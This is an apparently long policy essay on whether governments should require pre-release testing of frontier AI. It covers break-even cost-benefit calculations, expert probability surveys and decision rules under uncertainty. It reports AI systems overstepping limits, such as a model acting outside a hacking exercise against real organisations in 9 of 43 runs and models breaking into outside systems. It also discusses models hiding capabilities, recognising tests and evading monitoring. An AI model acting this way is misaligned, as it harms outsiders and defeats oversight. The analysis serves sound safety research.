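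Even if the rule passed the calculation, the agency would still need to offset the $1 billion with repeals under Executive Order 14192. *Could regulatory cost benefit analysis stop frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively suggests that agency staff treat the analysis as something of an afterthought, and notes that other agencies, lobbyists and political appointees could try to stop a rule at almost any point in the process. Their opposition seems more likely than the calculation to block the rule.

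### The same rule in pounds

Suppose the British version of the rule costs £100 million a year, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would kill 100,000 people. If each life is valued at £2.5 million, the rule breaks even when it lowers the annual probability of that catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. British officials would call this figure a switching value.

Updating the £2.5 million is more complicated than in the American case, because British departments value life in several ways. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) describes the value of a prevented fatality, which works much like the American measure, and the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. The health department uses the Green Book's £70,000 per QALY when it appraises policies.

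On that basis, the loss of 40 healthy years is valued at £2.8 million, which moves the break-even cut to 1 in 2,800. If officials discount those years at 1.5%, the loss is about £2.1 million and the cut is 1 in 2,100. NICE, the body that recommends treatments for the health service, generally uses only £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. At £20,000, without discounting, the rule would need a cut of 1 in 800. The method of valuing a life therefore affects the result more in Britain than in the United States, though far less than the number of deaths does.

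The harder problem is what a British rule could achieve alone. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a virus designed with a model banned in Britain could still spread there. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict and broad rules could deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without much reducing the global risk, but that doing nothing would leave the country with few tools to defend them. A £100 million British rule may be worse value than the more expensive American one if developers respond by releasing their models everywhere except Britain.

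The Green Book's balanced judgement could favour the rule whatever the switching value, but officials would still need evidence that testing works.

### A death in year 20

Discounting makes no difference to these figures if this year's tests reduce this year's danger, because the cost and the benefit fall in the same year and are discounted equally. Discounting matters when money spent now prevents a death much later. For example, a test might stop the release of an open-weight model that attackers would otherwise have kept and used for decades.

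A death prevented in year 20 counts as 0.26 of one prevented today at a 7% discount rate, 0.55 at 3% and 0.74 at 1.5%, the health rate in the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change*, a notice about the February 2026 Green Book. For the catastrophe that kills a million Americans, the required cut would be about 1 in 3,700 at 7%, 1 in 7,900 at 3% and 1 in 10,500 at 1.5%, compared with 1 in 14,200 without discounting. Even at 7%, the required cut is less than four times as large as it is without discounting.

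The ten-year horizon for British regulations has a much larger effect. A death in year 20 falls outside it and counts as zero, so preventing such deaths cannot justify the rule, however much it reduces the risk. The February 2026 edition of the Green Book added a test with lower discount rates, but the Department for Transport says the test is for projects lasting more than 50 years. In the United States, OMB lets analysts choose a period long enough to cover a rule's important effects.

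### Two estimates of what prevention is worth

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied ordinary American cost-benefit methods to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They counted only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next century at 17% or more, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Each American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

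Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe kills five-ninths of the world's population, and Americans die at the same rate as everyone else, that cut saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range for 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then assume the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. At a 7% discount rate, the benefit is still worth $646 billion, well above the cost.

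These assumptions about money and time are deliberately cautious, but the assumption about effectiveness has much less support. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what is known about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. On their cautious figures, however, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so a cut of 0.05 points would not justify the cost.

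Their result also doesn't show that the testing rule would pass. The package includes at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance research, and it doesn't include compulsory testing. The case is strongest for pandemics, because history gives a rough idea of how often they happen. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly risk of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. An agency could use this argument for the part of the rule that covers biological weapons, if it could show that AI models increase the risk of such a pandemic and that testing reduces it.

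Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the value of future generations. They argue that a government that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of all possible descendants would impose sacrifices voters would reject. About 80% of the American life-years in their calculation belong to people already alive. They also point out that a measure too expensive for one country can be worth funding if several countries share the cost, which would help with the British problem.

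Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looked for the best amount to spend on AI risk alone. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. Society faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the main case. Spending an amount x reduces that risk to:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The person keeps spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption.

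In the main case, the initial risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones values a remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times yearly consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

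Optimal spending falls quickly as spending becomes less effective. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the optimum is 5.9% of GDP. If spending is five times less effective than in the main case, the optimum is zero, even though the risk is still 1% and a life is still valued at $10 million. A large risk is therefore not enough to justify a safety measure in Jones's model.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. Optimal safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, because the risk was tiny or the spending did little. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they do not mean that safety spending has a one-in-three chance of being useless. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is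 "way bigger than anything we’re spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and the invented rule costs about a third of one per cent of that.

Some larger estimates don't account for a rule's effectiveness. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that even at a 1% risk of extinction, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But their comparison assumes that the payment makes the good outcome certain, so the result measures the value of complete safety, which no testing rule can provide.

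### Counting delay as a cost

Jones takes it as given that AI will be developed, so safety spending in the model does not postpone any of AI's benefits. The invented rule might. If D is the yearly value of the services people lose through delay, and L is the number of people who die each year because a treatment or safety device arrives later, the break-even cut becomes:

p = (C + D) / (N × V) + L / N

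Suppose new models would bring Americans an extra $60 billion of benefits a year, and testing delays them by a month. D is then $5 billion, five times the cost of the tests. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the required cut rises from 1 in 14,200 to about 1 in 2,400. If the delay also causes 1,000 deaths a year, it rises to 1 in 700. A higher value of life (V) would then lower the required cut only slightly, because V does not appear in the last term. Even for a catastrophe that kills every American, the rule would need a cut of about 1 in 240,000, twenty times the cut needed without the delay.

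Nobody knows the real values of D and L. They could be close to zero if developers test while they finish a model, and an agency that wanted its rule to pass would have good reason to design the rule to allow that.

*Important question*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that the cost of a regulation also kills people, because those who lose income can spend less on their own safety. If every $100 million of lost income leads to one death (an assumed figure), the rule's $1 billion cost causes ten deaths a year. When only deaths are counted, the rule saves lives overall if it cuts the yearly probability of a million-death catastrophe by more than 1 in 100,000, a lower threshold than the ordinary break-even of 1 in 14,200. The argument is stronger against expensive rules that save few people.

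Counting lost benefits can reverse the case for caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the health and income that science produces with the added risk of biological catastrophe. The two balance if that added risk is a 0.16% chance of death per year, equivalent to losing half of humanity once every 320 years. That is about 77 times the figure derived from superforecasters' estimates and about four times the one from domain experts, so science remains worth its risk on either figure. Under the most pessimistic forecast, its returns fall by about 28%. Break-even analysis is most useful when, as here, the disputed estimates all fall on the same side of the break-even point.

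Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and paying customers. If more computing power for safety research comes from the customers' share, they get worse service for a while, but stronger models still arrive on time. If it comes from research on stronger models, those models arrive later. This delay is a large loss if the developer could turn its research chips over to customers as soon as the research was finished, and a small one if it could not.

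In Gan's main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan describes these numbers as conditional on the scenario, which includes an assumption about how well safety research works. The model concerns research rather than testing, but the same choice would arise if tests needed a large share of a developer's chips.

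The longer a delay lasts, the more it matters to people who are ill or old now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues from their interests that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Jones found in an earlier model that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, though *The AI Dilemma*, another writer's extension of that model, finds that the case weakens if the economy can also grow without deploying advanced AI. A month of testing matters much less, provided it is not extended.

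### The questions in Brussels and Beijing

Officials in Brussels and Beijing could reach a decision on the rule without calculating p.

| Where | What officials would ask | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Is the danger more than hypothetical? | Studies of the help models give to novices; records of agents that escaped from tests |
| EU | How much risk is society willing to accept? | Surveys and public debate, though the choice is political |
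| EU | Would the tests reduce the danger, and would a milder duty do as well? | Trials of how often tests catch dangerous models; results from developers that only test and report |
| EU | Do similar products carry similar duties? | Comparison with approval rules for medicines and aircraft |
| EU | What are the costs of acting and of not acting? | Testing bills, length of delays, incident reports |
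| China | Does the rule serve both development and security? | Directions from the leadership; estimates of how far Chinese developers would fall behind |
| China | Can officials keep the danger under control if the model is released? | Limited pilots; drills in shutting a model down or restoring an earlier version |
| China | Can regulators apply the test consistently? | A technical standard with agreed tasks and pass marks; spot checks by a second laboratory |
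| China | Could the rule itself cause trouble? | Consultation with ministries, companies and local governments |

In Brussels, much of the argument would be about the ban on releasing a model that fails. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce the risks, so supporters would have to show that an automatic ban protects people better than the existing duties. A developer could argue in court that the Commission's power to restrict or recall a dangerous model gives the same protection in a less restrictive way. Supporters' best answer is that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, but the developer's objection is stronger for a model that stays on its own computers.

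The legal change would be smaller in China, where companies must already assess and register a chatbot before offering it to the public. Officials could add weapons and loss of control to the compulsory tests, but they would need a stricter pass mark than the present 90%. If the best Chinese model failed while an American competitor was already on sale, the leadership would have to decide how much delay to accept, because evidence about the model's danger would not be enough to settle what to do.

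Better evidence of how well the tests work would help all four governments. Researchers could build a dangerous ability into some models, hide it, mix those models with harmless ones and count how many the testers find. The result might be too optimistic, because a real model could hide its abilities in ways the researchers had not thought of. But European officials could use it to judge whether the rule is suitable, and Chinese officials could use it to set a standard. In Washington, a catch rate of 50% would be too low to justify the $1 billion rule against a catastrophe that would kill a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, even if testing caused no delay and every model caught was made safe. A rate of 80% would be enough under the same assumptions.

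## Whether experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe can support policy

The 1 in 10,000 chance and the cost of the rule in that last calculation were both invented. Nobody can calculate a real chance from past events, because AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind. Officials can ask people who study AI for their estimates, and researchers have collected thousands of them. But specialists disagree about whether a government may act on such numbers. Some accept an informed guess as evidence, while others think the state should not restrict anyone without evidence of harm that has already occurred or a tested account of how it would occur.

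### What the forecasters were asked

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. The question had no end date, so the same answer could reflect worry about 2030 or about 2400.

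A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1% (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The institute later chose 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them to investigate why they disagreed (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*).

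These exercises are now out of date, since the participants had not seen the models of 2025 and 2026. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts about 24 risks in a three-round Delphi survey (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The newest figures, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a standing panel that answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its members gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030.

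| Exercise | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5% |
| 22 people who disagreed, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% (concerned group), 0.12% (sceptics) |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm within five years, from dangerous AI capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
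| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Expert median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |

The Delphi study's 21.5% is far higher than the standing panel's forecast for 2030, which is 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Most of the gap probably comes from the definition of catastrophe. The Delphi study would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. A million deaths would also count, and at $13 million a life they are worth $13 trillion, 130 times as much. When the standing panel considered a smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, its experts gave a 62% chance by 2050. They expected a quarter of that chance to fall before 2031, which makes roughly 15%, not far from the Delphi figure. A minister who heard "a one in five chance of catastrophe" would probably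 imagine something much worse than many of the experts had in mind.

The answers also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, before hearing any of the discussion. People who attend such an event are not a random sample, and researchers who choose to answer a survey on the subject may not be either. Even in a well-chosen panel, the median does not show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each accounted for about half the variation in forecasts.

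Agreement among experts would not be enough to show that their probabilities are reliable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the 2023 question. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers'. The models learned from much the same text, so their answers are far from being 241 independent opinions. Human experts who read the same papers have the same problem to a lesser degree.

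### Three ways to justify a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think officials should ignore experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgement.

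An insurer estimates a driver's risk by induction, from accidents among similar drivers. Different definitions of "similar" might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Forecasters of AI extinction have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these helps much in estimating whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk, but that this estimate would apply to today's technology, not to the systems people fear. The lack of past cases therefore undermines low estimates as well as high ones.

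Astronomers can deduce the chance of an asteroid impact larger than any on record, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and physics links an asteroid's size to how often one like it arrives and how much damage it does. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies will respond, and nobody can model those in the same way. Some researchers have compared a computer's operations with the brain's to estimate when AI might match people. Even if that comparison were sound, it would not show whether people could control such an AI.

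The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and few participants changed their minds after months of argument. In their written reasons, participants offered the sort of speculation found in any conversation about superintelligence, with no special models or data.

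Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not make a forecaster's estimate of catastrophic risk reliable, because it cannot show whether the forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, an observer would need about a hundred million questions to identify the better forecaster with a standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

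Those totals depend on nearly all the questions being about ordinary events. A test made up of rare disasters would be far more sensitive to exaggerated probabilities. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated disasters should expect about ten of them to happen, and if none does, they have clearly exaggerated the risks. But even such a test would not resolve the deeper objection that skill at judging floods and coups may not carry over to a technology that does not yet exist.

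Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is that a democratic state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open-weight models would impose real losses on identifiable people, who are entitled to a better reason than someone else's guess. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, and concentrate on reasons why forecasts may be too high. American courts place much the same burden on agencies, whereas the EU's rules for medicines place it on the company seeking approval.

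They favour government measures that would help even if the risk were negligible, and see a use for forecasts of nearer events such as AI's effect on jobs. But they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied beneath the essay, rightly it seems, that someone who distrusts every estimate cannot be so sure of this one.

### Acting on a disputed number

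Officials already rely on structured expert judgement where records are insufficient. American nuclear regulators use it to assess earthquakes stronger than any measured near a power station. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, volcanologists gave the authorities probabilities for the next eruption, and an analyst gave more weight to the estimates of those who had done better on test questions with known answers. Circular A-4 and Britain's risk register also allow such judgements. These precedents support considering expert judgement, but they don't show that it is reliable for AI, because volcanologists can study other volcanoes while AI experts have no earlier AI catastrophe to study.

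Forecasters also defend probabilities as a way to hold people to their predictions. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let the public see who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement scenarios and verbal predictions. A warning of "a serious risk" can never be proved wrong, but a forecaster who said in 2024 that an AI agent had a 2% chance of breaking into an outside company by 2027 would now have to explain that low estimate. The defence works much better for such intermediate events than for extinction, because nobody would survive to score the forecasts.

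The more important reply is that governments implicitly judge the risk when they decide on a rule, even if they decline to estimate it. If officials reject a rule only because its benefits seem too small, they assume that it reduces the risk by less than some amount. That amount may be small even on the sceptical group's figure of 0.12%, which is about 1 in 62,000 a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100. If the catastrophe would kill every American, the hypothetical $1 billion testing rule breaks even when it removes about 1.3% of that risk, or about a quarter if the costs of a month's delay are included. On the concerned group's figure of 20%, removing less than 0.2% of the risk is enough in either case.

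So both groups could support a cheap rule that plainly worked, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. But Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that even the superforecasters' numbers are vast overestimates. If the sceptics' 0.12% is a hundred times too high, the rule would not be justified, however good its tests are. An official who adopted it would be relying on an estimate from people who could not tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

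Most surveys also leave out how much a rule would change the risk, which policymakers need to know to judge the rule. Forecasters have to assume some amount of safety work by companies and governments, but they rarely state how much. Saeri and colleagues came closest by asking experts for estimates both with and without "pragmatic" measures to reduce the risk. Without the measures, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With them, five remained above 10%, and all 24 were still above 5%. These estimates are beliefs about a loosely described set of measures, and the researchers warn against reading the percentages as real-world frequencies. Still, an analyst could use the difference between the two answers as a rough starting point for a break-even calculation.

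In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' judgement may be the best evidence available. But Lohn points out that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities, and that some decision rules do not need probabilities.

### Waiting for evidence, or making rules that produce it

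In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz then argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a novice can use a search engine to find the same laboratory instructions that a model provides, restricting the model has drawbacks without making anyone safer.

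There is a good case against basing a law on a guess. Such a law may miss the real danger, and it will be hard to repeal once companies and officials have organised their work around it. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan, took a more qualified view in 2024. They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, which would allow lighter measures on weaker evidence.

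Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that waiting will not by itself produce the evidence. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also find some harms easier to measure than others, and a record without accidents can mislead them. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on its tenth launch, in 1986, after nine successful flights had made engineers less attentive to warnings.

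Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how it must go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They concede that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule on AI, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections would supply the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, China three, and the United States and Britain one each, a public institute for AI safety. That count is out of date because China and California have both since introduced incident reporting.

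Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and note that five of the 17 authors of the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies. Readers should know about the ties. But the tobacco companies' bad faith does not make every request for evidence dishonest, and people have also come to regret some regulatory precautions. The argument about process rules is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Its weakness is that a company that has to document every danger it finds may give rivals or opposing lawyers useful material, and regulators can later turn a reporting duty into something stricter. Casper and colleagues answer that regulators would tighten the duty only if the reports persuaded them to, and that evidence is meant to inform such decisions.

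After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) delivered it in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, after a public consultation on a draft. Five of the report's writers had signed the 2024 article. Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside observed harm. By that standard, an official can act before a disaster happens but needs more evidence than a survey.

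Bommasani and colleagues recommend transparency about how developers test their models, with outside checks, and policies that generate evidence. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *California unveils landmark AI policy blueprint* summarises this advice as "trust but verify". The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the report as a framework for policymakers across the country, and Newsom signed the disclosure law SB 53 that September. The two sides of the dispute had therefore largely converged on process rules, but they still disagree about what should trigger a rule that stops a release.

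### What tests can measure

A single success in a test is enough to show that a model can do something. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *June 2026 progress report* that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, in tasks that would take people weeks. A failed test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time, or if it had not been holding back.

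Incidents add evidence about how AI models behave. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of runs, and nobody had a measured frequency for this kind of behaviour when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. But the figure describes one model in one unusual set-up. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from it, an analyst would still have to guess how often such conditions arise, how far an agent would go and whether people could stop it.

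The absence of incidents is harder to interpret. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. A fourth was in transcripts that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no others as severe. If that search missed nothing and the transcripts were typical of how people use the models, there is 95% confidence that anything worse happens less than once in 160 million runs. That rate would still allow about six such events in a billion runs, and the estimate fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

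Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend, is unlikely. The company claims that its models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that it has found no misalignment likely to cause great harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage. Almost every step of the argument relies on a probability expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes, and that dangerous tendencies could appear suddenly as models grow.

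In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they were unimpressed by much of the company's reasoning (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

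Reassurance based on AI's limited capability no longer holds once that capability grows, and it was growing quickly. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that AI speeds up its own development. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In reviewing Anthropic's previous report, METR (2026) had found that the company did not adequately support its conclusion and that a survey of its staff was little evidence about risk.

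Outsiders cannot check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are understandable, but they strengthen Casper and colleagues' case for giving the full documents to a regulator and an edited version to the public.

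### Evidence that each government can use

American analysts have the most scope to use probabilities and the greatest need to. They could put the standing panel's slow and rapid forecasts into a formal analysis, show the whole range and calculate whether the rule's benefits would at least equal its costs at each end. They would still have to defend the result in a government whose EPA would not put a dollar value on the benefits of clean air, which are far better studied. Test results and incidents would be easier to defend in court, where an agency may have to show that a risk is significant.

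European officials need a scientific assessment showing that the danger is more than conjecture, and a survey alone would probably not qualify. A survey could show that credible scientists hold a minority view, which the Commission's guidance lets officials take into account. The nine runs out of 43 and a company's internal risk assessment would each carry more weight. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand such internal assessments, whereas METR needed Anthropic's invitation to read one.

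In Britain, officials could place a forecast in one of the National Risk Register's probability bands without claiming precision. The standing panel's 0.08% by 2030 falls in the lowest band, below 0.2%, and its 1% falls in a higher one. The government also has its own measurements from the AI Security Institute, which ran the test in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds. Officials could compare such evidence with a switching value, the value at which the preferred policy would change.

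Chinese regulators can make policy without a probability of catastrophe. An international survey of experts might still make the leadership more willing to listen to its scientific advisers. A demonstration that a Chinese model had escaped from a test would help more, although the public might never learn about the demonstration.

### What would change a mind

The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the two groups' forecasts by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

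Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps explain why. Suppose researchers observe something ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. A sceptic who started at 0.12% should move to about 1.2%, and a believer who started at 20% should move to about 71%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To bring the sceptic up to 20%, the observation would have to be about 200 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one.

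A break-in during a badly configured test falls well short of that, because careless engineering explains much of it. A sceptic would find it much harder to explain away an agent that copied itself to outside computers, paid for its own servers and kept running for weeks while its developer tried to stop it. The same is true of a series of increasingly capable models that resisted correction more often despite better training.

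Believers are harder to reassure with good behaviour, since a model hiding its goals would also behave well. They need evidence that testing would have exposed such a model. Someone who sees a 20% chance that a model is secretly misaligned should lower that estimate only to about 11% after a clean result from a test that catches half of such models. If the test catches 95%, the estimate should fall to about 1%. Developers can estimate the catch rate by deliberately training misaligned models and checking how many their tests detect. Anthropic used its experience with such models in the August report, and based on that evidence alone, it rated severe hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

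## Whether an irreversible worst case should outweigh the cost of delay

Officials who cannot agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe still have to decide whether a developer may release its next model. Specialists disagree about what rule to use without agreed probabilities as much as they disagree about the evidence. Some would accept almost any other loss to avoid the worst outcome, because nobody could reverse human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Others reply that delay also harms people, and that a government determined to avoid every possible disaster could never act.

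### Three decision rules

Suppose a government can let a developer release a model now or make the developer wait a year while outsiders test the model. The model is either safe or dangerous, and nobody knows which. The values below are invented and are in points of public benefit. Waiting lowers the benefit by 30 points if the model is safe and greatly reduces the damage if it is dangerous.

| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
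|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1,000 |
| Wait a year and test | 70 | −200 |

To use expected value, an official needs p, the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing now is worth 100 − 1,100p on average and waiting is worth 70 − 270p, so waiting is better if p is above about 3.6%. In 2023, one group of forecasters put the danger from AI as a whole at 20% and another put it at 0.12%. Officials who used those two figures for p would choose opposite policies.

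Under maximin, the official chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 for releasing and −200 for waiting, so the official waits, whatever the value of p. The official would still wait if waiting gave up all 100 points of benefit.

Minimax regret accounts for forgone benefits. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state of the world. Releasing a dangerous model gives a regret of 800, and delaying a safe one gives a regret of 30. The official chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, which here is again to wait.

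The two rules give different answers when waiting achieves little. Suppose a foreign rival would release a similar model within the year, so that waiting leads to −980 instead of −200 if such models are dangerous. Maximin still favours waiting, because its worst case is 20 points better than that of releasing. But the regret from releasing is now only 20, less than the 30 from waiting, so minimax regret favours release. Expected value also favours release if p is below 60%.

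Minimax regret doesn't require an estimate of p, but with two policies and two states, if neither policy is better in both states, it always gives the same answer as expected value with p at 50%. With more policies or more states, the two methods can give different answers. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, considers it arbitrary to treat unknown probabilities as equal, since by assumption nobody has a reason to think they are.

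The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts an example, published by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in 1997, in which maximin opposes intervention. A lake is dying, and officials can add a chemical that might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. The harm to the animals is valued at −5 and the death of the lake at −12. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will recover only with the chemical, recover without it, or die either way. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome of adding the chemical is a dead lake and sick animals (−17), while the worst outcome of doing nothing is a dead lake (−12). Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because its maximum regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

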